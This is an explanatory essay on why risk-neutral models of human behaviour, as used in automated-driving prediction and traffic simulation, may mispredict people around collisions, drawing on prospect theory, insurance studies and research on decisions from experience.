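# Why risk-neutral models of human behaviour fail where collisions and other catastrophes are possible

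## What is a risk-neutral model of a person, and who uses one?

A risk-neutral model of a person is a mathematical model in which the person ranks actions only by their average reward or average penalty. Two actions with the same average count as equally good, however bad the worst outcome of either. Engineers build such models into automated cars and mobile robots, which have to predict what the people around them will do next, and into traffic simulators. This simplification seems less harmless when one possible outcome is a collision than when the outcomes differ by only a few seconds.

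Suppose a driver behind a car that brakes erratically can either follow closely or hang back and let other cars slip into the gap. In this example, where all the numbers are invented, following closely loses the driver 10 seconds over the trip and hanging back loses 30. Following closely also carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of a crash, which hanging back avoids. To compare a crash with lost time, both must be in the same unit, so the model counts a crash as 1,000,000 lost seconds, or about eleven and a half days. The average loss is then 10 + (1,000,000 ÷ 100,000) = 20 seconds for following closely and 30 seconds for hanging back, so a risk-neutral driver follows closely.

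The rule that turned seconds and crashes into numbers is a cost function, which gives each outcome a number for how bad it is for the person. A reward function is the same thing with the sign reversed. An action's expected cost is the average of its possible outcomes' costs, weighted by their probabilities. The collision cost is the number given to a crash, and in this example it determines which action the driver chooses. At 2,000,000 the two actions have the same expected cost, and above that the same risk-neutral driver hangs back.

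Expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in 1944, relaxes one assumption of the risk-neutral model. The person still weights outcomes by their probabilities, but averages a function of the outcome that can be curved. If the function is a straight line, the person is risk-neutral. A slight curve reverses the choice in the example. When every cost is raised to the power 1.1, so that large costs grow faster than small ones, the average cost is about 52 for following closely and 42 for hanging back.

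### Noise is not caution

People do not always pick the action with the best average, and few modellers now assume that they do. The usual remedy is the noisily rational model, also called the Boltzmann model. Write R(a) for the average reward of action a. The model gives each action the probability

P(a) ∝ exp(θ R(a)),

where ∝ means "proportional to" and θ, which is zero or larger, is the rationality coefficient. At θ = 0 the person chooses at random; as θ grows, the person almost always takes the best action. Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, used the formula to steer a robot among several walking people. In their running example of a grocery shopper, the reward falls with the squared distance to the item and with the effort of walking, and the robot keeps a running estimate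 of the coefficient. When the shopper stops making for the shelf, low values of the coefficient gain weight and the forecast of where the shopper will go spreads out.

A wider forecast helps a robot keep its distance, but it does not predict that a person will be cautious. In the driving example, R is −20 for following closely and −30 for hanging back, so the modelled chance of following closely is 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−10θ)). That is 50 per cent at θ = 0, 73 per cent at θ = 0.1 and over 99 per cent at θ = 0.5. No permitted value of θ brings it below 50 per cent. If 80 drivers in 100 hang back, the best fit with these values of R is θ = 0, which still gives only a 50 per cent chance of hanging back. More generally, no value of θ makes a suboptimal action the most likely one, according to a Stanford AI Lab article on 2020 work by Minae Kwon and colleagues.

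This is because θ multiplies every reward, so it changes the size of the gap between two averages but not its sign. It therefore affects how consistently the person picks the action with the best average, but not which action that is. Noise can make one kind of behaviour more common when more of the options are versions of it. If the modeller lists three ways of hanging back and one of following closely, a driver who chooses at random hangs back three times in four. But that results from how the modeller divided up the options, and it would happen even if crashes carried no penalty.

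### Where the cost function comes from

The example took its costs as given, but real drivers do not state theirs, so modellers infer a person's cost function from observed actions, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. Typically the modeller lists features of a trajectory, such as speed, harsh acceleration and distance to the car ahead, treats the cost as a weighted sum of them, and searches for weights under which the recorded actions look like good choices. According to Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017) in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, the method is attractive because a modeller who has learned what a person cares about can predict that person's behaviour in scenes that the recordings do not contain.

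Infinitely many reward functions could explain the same behaviour, as the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes. A common way to choose among them is maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which applies the noisily rational formula to whole trajectories. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) explains that the probability of a trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its total reward, and that the modeller picks the weights that make the recorded trajectories as probable as possible. At the best fit, the model's average feature values match those in the recordings.

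According to Singh and colleagues, this work usually assumes that people minimise the expected value of a random cost. Lazzati and Metelli (2024) say in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* that the later models, including the noisy ones, make the same assumption. They write that a person's attitude to risk is "only indirectly captured by the reward function".

### Current models

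Researchers still routinely assume that people are risk-neutral. *Realistic pedestrian-driver interaction modelling using multi-agent RL with human perceptual-motor constraints* (Wang, Dogar and Markkula, 2025) explicitly builds on the theory that humans act to maximise expected rewards. Its simulated pedestrian earns 40 points for reaching the far kerb, minus half a point for each second taken, and loses 40 if a car hits it. The model makes the pedestrian more human by adding blurred vision and the mechanics of walking, but it doesn't add risk aversion.

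*A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (Wang, Ebel and colleagues, 2026) describes another simulated pedestrian, built for testing automated cars and trained to maximise its average discounted score. The pedestrian gains 40 points for crossing and loses 120 for being hit, 3 for a near miss and 0.2 for each second that passes.

Such scores imply how much risk of injury a pedestrian should accept to save time. In the 2026 model, being hit instead of arriving lowers the score by 160 points, and waiting ten seconds lowers it by 2. Leaving aside discounting and the smaller terms, this pedestrian should accept an extra 1 in 80 chance of being hit to save ten seconds. In the 2025 model, the chance is about 1 in 16. Few people would knowingly accept either risk. Neither number comes from measuring how much people dread being hit; the 2025 team kept the value of 40 because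 early trials with it gave reasonable crossing behaviour. Still, the 2026 model reproduced the direction of ten documented pedestrian habits, such as hesitating more in dense traffic, so a strange trade-off between time and injury need not stop a model from reproducing behaviour in ordinary crossings.

Models of drivers follow the same pattern. In *Game-Theoretic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Competitive Human Driving*, Song (2026) predicts when drivers on German motorways will cut into a small gap. The modelled driver averages the value of cutting in over the other driver's possible responses, yielding or holding speed, and then chooses by the noisily rational formula. In three of Song's four learned models, however, the value of cutting in is the same whichever way the other driver responds, so the averaging has no effect. Song also points out that the fit absorbs the rationality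 coefficient into the weights. Doubling the coefficient and halving every weight leaves all predictions unchanged, so the coefficient and the weights cannot be estimated separately from recordings.

In *Pride and Prejudice*, a study of lane changes, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) avoid that ambiguity by fixing the coefficient at 1. They learn most of the weights from recorded traffic but set the weight on a collision to −10 by hand, to make the model safer.

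Modellers often have to set the crash penalty by hand, because recordings of normal traffic contain few or no crashes. In *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections*, Khakpour, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted ten parameters to each of 819 vehicles at intersections in Washington, D.C., but could not determine from the recorded paths how much weight drivers place on avoiding a predicted conflict. When they simulated tighter conflicts than any in the recordings, 43 per cent ended in a collision. The figure fell to zero when they set that weight and the steering weight from safety and comfort targets and stiffened the penalty for contact. These changes made the simulator safer, but they are not evidence of how much the 819 drivers minded the prospect of a crash.

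Work on small one-person vehicles had a similar result. *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026) used the maximum-entropy method to fit its weights to pairs of people driving next to each other, but reports that several weights in the working planner differ from the fitted ones.

Some models outside this family also average over outcomes. In active inference, a theory in which an organism acts to avoid surprising observations, a driver picks the plan with the lowest "expected free energy". In *Emotion in an active inference model of human driving* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026), this score averages over predicted outcomes, including possible collisions, and is lower for plans that reduce uncertainty.

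Many traffic models do not assume risk neutrality. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) describes popular simulators that move cars by simple rules or replay recorded trips, and learning systems that copy recorded drivers without inferring what those drivers want. A finding against risk neutrality does not directly apply to these models.

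### Three meanings of "risk neutral"

In its simplest economic sense, "risk-neutral" means indifferent to spread in money or time. A risk-neutral person has no preference between a route that always takes 30 minutes and one that takes 20 or 40 with equal odds. An experimenter can test this by offering the two routes, because minutes are defined independently of the person's preferences.

Modellers of drivers usually use "risk-neutral" more loosely, to mean that the person minimises the average of a fitted cost. That cost need not be measured in minutes or money, and it can include as large a crash penalty as the modeller likes. If a collision has a cost of 3,000,000 in the opening example, following closely has an average cost of 40, so the driver stays further back. A fitted cost can also capture most of what expected utility adds, because the cost assigned to each outcome can already include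 the curvature of the utility function.

The exception is a total that builds up step by step. Lazzati and Metelli imagine a choice between a sure €50 and a gamble that pays €150 or nothing. They expect most people to gamble if they have already earned €1,000 and to take the sure money if they have earned nothing. A model that adds up rewards and considers only the current situation predicts the same choice in both cases. Lazzati and Metelli also prove that the curve changes nothing when the outcome of every action is certain. A model that scores a single predicted future can therefore represent an attitude to risk only through its penalties.

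"Risk-neutral" can also mean taking probabilities at face value, so that a 1 in 100,000 chance is weighted as exactly 1 in 100,000. Expected utility keeps this assumption but drops indifference to spread. With the collision cost back at 1,000,000, a driver who acts as if the chance of a crash were 3 in 100,000 gets an average of 40 and hangs back. Nobody could use this one choice to distinguish that driver from one who takes the odds at face value and minds a crash three times as much.

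An experiment can refute one of these assumptions without refuting the others. If people refuse the route that takes 20 or 40 minutes, they are not indifferent to spread in time, but a modeller can make the penalty rise faster than the minutes and still take the average. Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 paradox, which Singh and colleagues retell, instead concerns how people handle probabilities. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion. People prefer to draw from the known urn when red pays $10, and still prefer it when black does. Since the only prizes are $10 and nothing, no curve relating money to its value can explain the pattern. No single estimate of the share of red balls in the second urn fits both choices either.

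Averaging a fitted cost is the hardest of the three to refute, because the collision cost can always be changed to fit any single choice. Refuting it requires choices at several levels of risk. Suppose a driver will give up at most 30 seconds to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of a crash, and at most 1,000 seconds to remove a 1 in 1,000 chance. The first choice implies a collision cost of 3,000,000 seconds and the second a cost of 1,000,000 seconds. If a lost second matters equally in both choices, no single collision cost fits both, but giving extra weight to the smaller probability would explain the difference.

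### The claim to be tested

The claim is that risk-neutral models mispredict people's behaviour where crashes are possible, because people give rare, severe losses more weight than their probability and size warrant. Singh and colleagues made a version of this claim after comparing two models of ten people in a driving simulator. They concluded that people are often far from risk neutral, and that a model that ignores this predicts their behaviour less well, especially where a collision can occur. One way to give a loss extra weight is to act as if it were more probable than it is, which is called overweighting.

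We can say that someone overweights a crash only if we know how bad the crash would be for them. The driver who hangs back in the opening example gives the crash too much weight only if other evidence shows that it would be no worse for that driver than losing 1,000,000 seconds. Even a proven bias would not by itself invalidate risk-neutral models. A risk-neutral model with a larger collision penalty could still predict how people drive, despite misdescribing their psychology, if the penalty imitates the extra weight closely enough over the range of risks that drivers meet.

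## How heavily do people weigh rare losses when they are told the odds?

It is hard to measure how bad a crash would be for a particular person. The harm from losing money is easier to measure, because researchers can infer from the person's other choices how much a given sum matters to them. Most of the evidence therefore comes from small-stakes gambles and insurance policies.

### Prospect theory

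In *Prospect Theory* (1979), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked 72 people to imagine choosing between a certain loss of 5 Israeli pounds and a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 5,000, which was more than a typical family's monthly income. Both options lose 5 pounds on average, so a risk-neutral person would have no preference, but 83 per cent of the participants preferred the certain loss. When the sums were gains, 72 per cent preferred the 1 in 1,000 chance.

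Kahneman and Tversky explained such choices with two curves. The first, the value function, scores each outcome by how far it lies above or below a reference point, usually the person's current position. It is steeper for losses than for gains, so losing $100 hurts more than winning $100 pleases. They called this loss aversion. The curve also flattens farther from the reference point in both directions, so an increase in a loss from $1,100 to $1,200 matters less than an increase from $100 to $200. The second curve, the probability weighting function w(p), converts a stated probability p into its weight in the choice.

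Their 1992 version, cumulative prospect theory, gives both curves a formula. A gamble with outcomes x₁, x₂ and so on has the value

V = π₁v(x₁) + π₂v(x₂) + …

where v(x) = x^0.88 for gains and v(x) = −2.25(−x)^0.88 for losses. The decision weights π come from the weighting function

w(p) = p^δ ÷ (p^δ + (1 − p)^δ)^(1/δ),

with δ = 0.69 for losses and 0.61 for gains. Tversky and Kahneman estimated these numbers from the choices of 25 graduate students. If δ were 1, w(p) would equal p and the person would take probabilities at face value.

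The theory is "cumulative" because an outcome's weight depends on its rank. The worst loss has a weight of w(p), where p is its probability. The weight of a milder loss is w applied to the probability of a loss at least that bad, minus w applied to the probability of a worse one. Suppose a manoeuvre carries a 1 per cent chance of a serious crash and a 4 per cent chance of a scrape. The crash has a weight of w(0.01), or about 4 per cent, and the scrape has a weight of w(0.05) − w(0.01), or about 7 per cent. The crash's weight is therefore about four times its probability, while the scrape's is less than twice its probability.

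Together the curves produce what Tversky and Kahneman called the fourfold pattern. Most people will pay more than $2.50 to escape a 10 per cent chance of losing $25, but less than $22.50 to escape a 90 per cent chance of it. So the theory predicts that people are cautious when a loss is unlikely and inclined to gamble when it is likely. These attitudes reverse for gains, because people value a small chance of winning $25 at more than its average payoff and a large chance at less.

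On the 1992 loss curve, people weigh a 1 per cent chance of a loss as if it were about 4 per cent, a 0.1 per cent chance as if it were 0.84 per cent, and a one-in-a-million chance as if it were 72 in a million. The last figure is an extrapolation, because the lowest odds in the 1992 experiment were 1 per cent, which is 10,000 times higher. Kahneman and Tversky warned in 1979 that people may either ignore or overweight extremely unlikely events, so the curve is least reliable for probabilities as low as those of crashes.

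The formulas can be applied to the driver in the opening example, who chooses between following closely (10 lost seconds and a 1 in 100,000 chance of a crash as bad as 1,000,000 lost seconds) and hanging back (30 lost seconds). Loss aversion makes no difference if the driver counts every lost second as a loss, because the factor of 2.25 multiplies both options. The value function flattens for large losses, which shrinks the crash relative to the lost seconds and so favours following closely. If the driver takes the odds at face value, the totals are about 9 for following closely and 20 for hanging back, where lower is better. The weighting function makes the 1 in 100,000 chance act like 35 in 100,000, which raises the total for following closely to about 75. The model therefore predicts that the driver hangs back, but only because of a part of the weighting curve that nobody has measured.

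### Paying to avoid a small loss

Insurance lets researchers study similar choices made with people's own money. A deductible is the part of each claim that the customer pays, and a lower deductible means a higher premium. Sydnor (2010), in *(Over)insuring Modest Risks*, found that most customers of a home insurer chose low deductibles, even though these cost much more than they were worth on average. A typical customer paid about $100 a year to have a deductible of $500 instead of $1,000. Fewer than one in twenty of these customers made a claim in a year, so the extra cover was worth less than $25 a year on average.

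A risk-neutral customer would not pay that. Expected utility theory offers an explanation in which people don't overweight rare losses. Each dollar matters more to people when they are poorer, so doubling a loss more than doubles how much it hurts. But when Sydnor fitted a standard model of this kind, the value of an extra dollar had to fall implausibly fast as wealth rose.

The economist Matthew Rabin had already shown why. Suppose a person would refuse a 50-50 bet to lose $10 or gain $11 at any level of wealth. If that person maximises expected utility, the $11 gained must be worth no more than the $10 lost. Because each further dollar is worth no more than the one before, the value of an extra dollar must fall by at least an eleventh over the $21 between losing and winning. The person would still refuse the bet when $21 richer, so each further $21 removes at least another eleventh of the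 remaining value. By the time the person is about $900 richer, an extra dollar is worth less than 2 per cent of what it is worth today.

The value people place on extra money doesn't fall fast enough as they get richer to explain why they refuse small favourable bets, and assuming it does implies absurd choices about large ones. Rabin (2000), in *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion*, considers someone who, at every level of wealth, turns down a 50-50 bet to lose $100 or gain $110. If the only reason is that extra money matters less to them as they get richer, they must also turn down a 50-50 bet to lose $1,000 or gain any sum. This holds for any utility curve in which each extra dollar adds some utility, but no more than the dollar before it.

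The argument does not need the strong assumption that the person would refuse the small bet at every level of wealth. If someone refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $105 whenever they own less than $350,000, then when they own $340,000 they will also refuse an even chance of losing $4,000 or gaining $635,670.

Rabin's theorem is only indirectly relevant to rare crashes. Its bets are 50-50, so it does not show that people overweight small probabilities, and Rabin himself favoured loss aversion as the explanation for why people turn such bets down. The theorem also concerns modest stakes, and Rabin thought the diminishing value of money probably explains much of people's caution about very large financial risks. The theorem therefore rules out the diminishing value of money as the reason people buy low deductibles, but a driver's dread of a fatal crash could still come from how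 bad the crash would be.

### Separating curved utility from distorted odds

Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2013), in *The Nature of Risk Preferences*, measured curvature and probability distortion together. They studied 4,170 American households that had each chosen three deductibles from the same insurer, for car collisions, other damage to the car such as theft or hail ("comprehensive" cover), and the home. They used more than a million yearly records for each type of insurance to estimate each household's chance of a claim. The average chance was 6.9 per cent a year for collision, 2.1 per cent for comprehensive and 8.4 per cent for home.

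A single choice between two deductibles cannot show why a household is cautious. Suppose a household with a 5 per cent chance of a claim will pay at most $50 to cut its deductible from $1,000 to $500. Its utility may be linear in money while it acts as if the chance were 10 per cent, since 10 per cent of $500 is $50, or it may use the actual 5 per cent but mind large losses disproportionately.

A third deductible makes it possible to tell the two explanations apart. If the household treats the odds as double what they are, a second cut, from $500 to $250, is worth 10 per cent of $250, which is $25. If its utility is curved, the second cut is worth less than half as much as the first, because the first has already removed the largest losses. With enough curvature to explain the $50, the second cut is worth $18.61. The households chose from menus of at least five deductibles at varying prices,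 so Barseghyan and colleagues could estimate both effects. They did not assume a particular formula for how households distort the odds.

They found that households acted as if a 2 per cent chance of a claim were 8 per cent, a 5 per cent chance 11 per cent and a 10 per cent chance 16 per cent. The model already allowed for inconsistent choices through the same exponential formula as the noisily rational model, so the overweighting is in addition to noise. The following table gives the most a household would pay to cut its deductible from $1,000 to $500 under three versions of the model.

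| Chance of a claim | Risk-neutral | Curved utility only | Distorted odds and curved utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $10 | $34 | $57 |
| 5% | $25 | $75 | $75 |
| 10% | $50 | $131 | $104 |

The model with curved utility alone predicts about the right level of caution at 5 per cent, but it predicts that caution changes too much with the odds. It also has the problem Rabin identified. A person whose utility had the fitted curvature at every level of wealth would refuse a 50-50 bet with a possible loss of $54, whatever the prize. Allowing for distorted odds cut the estimated curvature to a twentieth of that, but a person with this lower curvature at every level of wealth would still refuse any 50-50 bet with a possible loss of $1,100. The curvature estimate depends heavily on the formula for utility. With a different standard formula, the curvature nearly vanished, while the distortion of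 the odds remained.

Loss aversion does not explain the pattern either. In its original form it has no effect, because every outcome of an insurance policy is a loss. In Botond Kőszegi and Rabin's later version, a household that makes a claim feels a loss compared with the claim-free year it might have had. A feeling strong enough to make households treat a 2 per cent chance as 8 per cent would also make them treat a 10 per cent chance as nearly 40 per cent, but the estimate is 16 per cent.

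The households also differed widely. When Barseghyan and colleagues let each household have its own curve, the average curve barely changed, but the weights for the middle 95 per cent of households ranged from a quarter of the average to 2.7 times it. Households at the top of that range would treat a 5 per cent chance of a loss as if it were about 30 per cent, while those at the bottom would treat it as less than 3 per cent and so give the loss too little weight.

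### How far down does the curve go?

The insurance estimates match the laboratory curve well where both have data. The table compares the 1992 loss curve with the curve fitted to the households and extends both to much smaller probabilities.

| Actual chance | Weight on the 1992 loss curve | Weight on the household curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 16% |
| 5% | 11% | 11% |
| 2% | 6.2% | 8.3% |
| 1% | 4.0% | 7.5% |
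| 0.1% | 0.84% | 6.7% |
| 1 in a million | 0.0072% | 6.7% |

When the chance of a loss is between 2 and 10 per cent, the curves are never more than about two percentage points apart, but at one in a million they differ by a factor of about 900. The weight in the 1992 formula falls to zero as the chance of a loss does, while the household curve levels off at almost 7 per cent. Taken literally, the household curve implies that people would pay almost as much to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of a loss as a 1 per cent chance. Barseghyan and colleagues do not claim that. They had little data below 1 per cent and urged caution about applying their results outside insurance. Good agreement at a few per cent is therefore almost no guide to the weight people give a one-in-a-million crash.

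Another limit is that a deductible of a few hundred dollars is a small loss compared with a catastrophe. A household that pays too much to avoid a $500 bill may treat the loss of its house quite differently, and many people fail to insure against disasters at all.

### Distorted odds or mistaken beliefs?

If an experimenter in a laboratory tells people that the chance of a loss is 5 per cent and they act as if it were 11 per cent, they have not simply been misinformed. Insurers do not usually tell customers their chance of a claim, so a household with a true chance of 5 per cent might act as if it were 11 per cent either because it knows the odds and overweights them or because it believes the chance is 11 per cent.

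Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2013), in *Distinguishing Probability Weighting from Risk Misperceptions in Field Data*, showed that probability weighting and mistaken beliefs about risk give exactly the same predictions when a single loss either happens or does not, so no amount of such data can separate them. Their predictions differ when two losses are possible and the customer's choice of deductibles determines which is worse. A mistaken belief about the chance of hail stays the same whatever the deductible, but in cumulative prospect theory the weight on hail depends on whether it would cost the customer more than a collision, because the worse loss gets the larger boost. That gives the customer a reason to choose equal deductibles, so that neither loss is worse than the other.

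In simulations with 5,000 artificial customers, this reason had a large effect. The correlation between a customer's two deductibles was 0.70 when customers used probability weighting and 0.05 when they had mistaken beliefs. The simulations show what to look for, but they do not settle which explanation is true of real customers. The same test could be applied to driving, where a manoeuvre can change which of two possible accidents would be worse.

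The cause does not matter for predicting one simple choice, but it does matter for predicting what happens when something changes. Telling people the true odds should change their behaviour if they were misinformed, but may have no effect if they overweight odds that they already know. The cause also matters when the product changes. *Estimating Risk Preferences in the Field* (Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of households facing a 5 per cent chance of losing $10,000. It explains the same demand for full insurance in two ways, first with curved utility alone and then with households that act as if the chance were 10 per cent. Both models reproduce the demand exactly, but when every policy has to carry a $2,500 deductible, the model with curved utility predicts that more households will buy than the other model does.

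### Replications and a test of prediction

In *Replicating Patterns of Prospect Theory for Decision Under Risk*, Kai Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) gave the original 1979 questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries. The results replicated for 94 per cent of the questions, although some effects were weaker. Both studies used hypothetical choices.

Jaspersen, Ragin and Sydnor (2019), in *Predicting Insurance Demand from Risk Attitudes*, used real money to test whether a person's choices in one setting can predict their choices in another. They first had 1,730 students and online workers choose among lotteries. Most overweighted small probabilities and underweighted large ones, for losses as well as gains. The median participant weighted losses 2.7 times as much as gains, close to Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimate of 2.25.

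The same people then risked losing part of what they had earned in a task at the start of the session. They chose how much of this possible loss to insure, from none to all of it, at twelve combinations of price and probability. Jaspersen and colleagues used each person's lottery choices to set the parameters of seventeen models, including expected utility and several versions of cumulative prospect theory. All seventeen predicted people's insurance purchases less accurately than random guesses did.

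People reacted much less to price than the models predicted. A simple expected-utility model overstated their response by a factor of more than six. People also insured a larger share of a loss when it was more likely, although all the models implied that they would insure at least as large a share of an unlikely loss as of a likely one. If overweighting rare losses were the main influence on these choices, people should have insured a larger share of the unlikely losses.

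At a given price and probability of loss, people who distorted probabilities more in the lotteries did buy slightly more insurance, and the link was stronger when the loss was unlikely, as prospect theory implies. But even a model fitted to some of a person's insurance choices predicted the rest less accurately than assuming that the person would always buy their own average amount. Measured attitudes to risk transferred poorly between lotteries and insurance even though both involved the same people, the same session and similar sums of money, so we can't assume that they transfer from lotteries to driving.

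### Is it risk, or is it difficulty?

Prospect theory describes how people choose between gambles, but not necessarily why. People may dislike a rare loss more than its probability warrants, or they may find gambles hard to evaluate and make similar mistakes about them. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, tried to separate these explanations by removing the risk while keeping the difficulty.

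He described each gamble as 100 boxes containing sums of money. In one gamble, ten boxes each held a loss of $25 and the other ninety held nothing. In the lottery version, the computer opened one box at random, so the participant had a 10 per cent chance of losing $25. In the other version, which he called a deterministic mirror, the participant received the average of all 100 boxes, a certain loss of $2.50. Anyone who valued this version differently was making a mistake that could cost them money.

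The main experiment had 184 online participants, and on average they made much the same errors in both versions. They treated the certain $2.50 loss as worse than $2.50, as they did the lottery. By Oprea's measure, the fourfold pattern was 97 per cent as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries, and apparent loss aversion was 80 per cent as strong. People who showed the pattern strongly in one version also tended to show it strongly in the other (correlation 0.62). If the pattern came purely from preferences about risk, everyone who showed it should have done so only in the lotteries, but just 14 per cent of participants did.

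Critics answered that many participants had not understood the task. Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity Comment*, found that 75 per cent of participants had made at least one error on the comprehension questions. Those participants chose plainly worse options 5 to 10 times as often as participants in earlier studies did. The remaining 25 per cent mostly valued the mirrors correctly but still valued the lotteries as prospect theory predicts. Critics added on the research blog Data Colada that Oprea's paper does not explain how difficulty would produce these particular errors.

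In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) objected that the questions were meant to teach the rules, and that errors fell sharply as participants received corrections. He also showed that the critics' result depends on using the median participant. Among participants who had made no errors, the average valuation of the mirrors still deviated in the direction of prospect theory, and about three-quarters of all deviations went that way. The correlation between the two versions also remained.

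Among participants who answered every question correctly, the typical person valued the riskless version correctly but the lottery incorrectly, which suggests that risk matters. A sizeable minority made the familiar errors even without risk, suggesting that difficulty also plays a part. The two sides disagree about how much of the pattern each factor explains, but both accept that people value lotteries roughly as prospect theory describes.

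If people overweight rare losses because they struggle to combine a printed sum with a printed probability, drivers, who see neither, may not overweight them at all, and practice and incentives might also reduce the overweighting. When Oprea repeated the experiment with university students and five times the stakes, the fourfold pattern shrank in both versions. But none of his gambles had a probability below 10 per cent, so we cannot tell from the experiment whether difficulty also explains the weight people give to much rarer losses.

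### Larger losses and losses other than money

Experimenters cannot ruin or injure their participants, so they rarely study losses that are both severe and real. Even modest losses in the laboratory usually come out of money the experimenter has just given the participants. Oprea, for instance, gave participants $30 before the gambles in which they could lose $25.

Helga Fehr-Duda and colleagues (2010) tested larger sums in *Rationality on the Rise*. When the possible gains were large, most people weighted them more closely to the stated odds. For losses, they found no consistent change in attitudes to risk as the stakes rose. This does not support the idea that people overweight the odds of a financial loss more as the loss gets larger, but the stakes were far from catastrophic.

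People seem to weigh the odds of a frightening loss differently from those of a purely financial one. In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001), Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20. The median answer was $1 when the chance was 1 per cent and $18 when it was 99 per cent. For a short, painful but harmless electric shock, the answers were $7 and $10. People would therefore pay about 6 per cent as much to avoid the 1 per cent chance of losing money as to avoid the 99 per cent chance, which is close to the 1992 curve. For the shock, they would pay 70 per cent as much. The questions were hypothetical, so nobody paid any money or received a shock.

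The comparison does not show how bad each person thought the shock would be. Thorsten Pachur, Ralph Hertwig and Roland Wolkewitz (2014) dealt with that problem in *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice* by first asking each participant how much they would pay to avoid various side effects of a medicine, such as insomnia or memory loss. Participants then chose between medicines with different chances of these side effects, and between gambles that replaced each side effect with the sum the participant had named for it. Many people made different choices in the two cases. They tended to take the probabilities into account when choosing between gambles, but did so less when choosing between medicines, where they tended to pick the one whose worst side effect was milder.

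If people think about crashes as these participants thought about shocks and side effects, they will give a very small chance of a crash far more weight than the 1992 curve implies. They will also react too little when that chance rises from very small to small. A risk-neutral model would then understate how careful people are when a crash is very unlikely and overstate how much more careful they become as the chance rises.

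## When do people give rare disasters too little weight?

When people judge a risk from outcomes they have seen, they often act as if a rare outcome were less likely than it is. Psychologists call these choices decisions from experience, as opposed to decisions from description, which people base on stated odds. A driver deciding how closely to follow another car knows the risk mainly from past trips, whereas participants in most of the experiments so far read the odds before they chose. The difference in how people choose in the two cases is called the description-experience gap.

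### Choosing from samples

Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, demonstrated the gap with 100 students in Israel. Half read the outcomes and probabilities of each option. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons on a screen. Clicking a button showed one outcome drawn at random from its gamble, and the students could click as often as they liked. When they felt confident, they picked one button for a single draw for real money.

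In one problem, students chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10 per cent chance of losing 32 points, with each point worth 2 cents. The gamble loses 3.2 points on average, so a risk-neutral person would take the certain loss. Of the students who read the odds, 64 per cent took it, compared with only 28 per cent of those who sampled. Only 25 students in each group faced any one problem, but in all six problems the groups differed in the direction that underweighting would produce. Five of the six differences were statistically significant.

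In this sampling design, people can try the options without consequence, and only their final choice counts. Researchers also use two designs in which every click counts. In the partial-feedback design, people see only the outcome of the button they chose, so they can learn about a risky option only by bearing its losses. In the full-feedback design, they also see what the other button would have paid. *The description–experience gap in risky choice* (Hertwig and Erev, 2009) reports that rare outcomes have too little influence on choices in all three designs. Driving is closest to partial feedback, because a driver who follows closely finds out how that trip ends but not how it would have ended with a longer gap.

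### Why small samples hide rare losses

The students in the 2004 experiment typically clicked 15 times per problem, or about seven times per button. If an event has probability p on each try, the chance of not seeing it in n independent tries is (1 − p)ⁿ. Someone who clicks seven times on a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of a loss therefore has a 48 per cent chance (0.9⁷) of never seeing the loss. To someone who never sees it, the gamble seems to lose nothing while the other button always loses 3 points, so gambling is a sensible response to the sample. Across the six problems, 78 per cent of students saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied.

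The same arithmetic applies to trips. Suppose a dangerous event has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening on each trip, and many people each make 500 trips.

| Times the event happens in 500 trips | Share of people | Frequency they experience |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 61% | None |
| Once | 30% | 1 in 500 |
| Twice or more | 9% | 1 in 250 or higher |

The average frequency across all these people is exactly 1 in 1,000, but nobody experiences that frequency. Most people have never seen the event, and everyone else has seen it at least twice as often as its true rate implies. Longer experience helps slowly, since it takes 693 trips before half of the people have experienced the event once. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, as for the crash in the opening example, then 69 per cent of people who make two trips a day for 50 years will never have a crash.

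### How large is the gap?

Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, reanalysed more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people from studies using the sampling design. People who sampled chose as if they underweighted the rare outcome 9.7 percentage points more often than people who read the odds. The gap was 13.4 points when measured by how many choices matched the predictions of cumulative prospect theory.

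The gap averaged 20.2 points when one option had a certain outcome, but only about 7.5 points when both were risky, partly because two risky options can each contain a rare outcome, and the effects can cancel. In the opening example, hanging back causes a certain delay of 30 seconds, but on a real road both manoeuvres carry some chance of a crash, so the smaller figure may be the better guide. However, when one option was certain, the gap grew as the rare outcome became rarer, and crashes are much rarer than the "rare" outcomes in a typical experiment.

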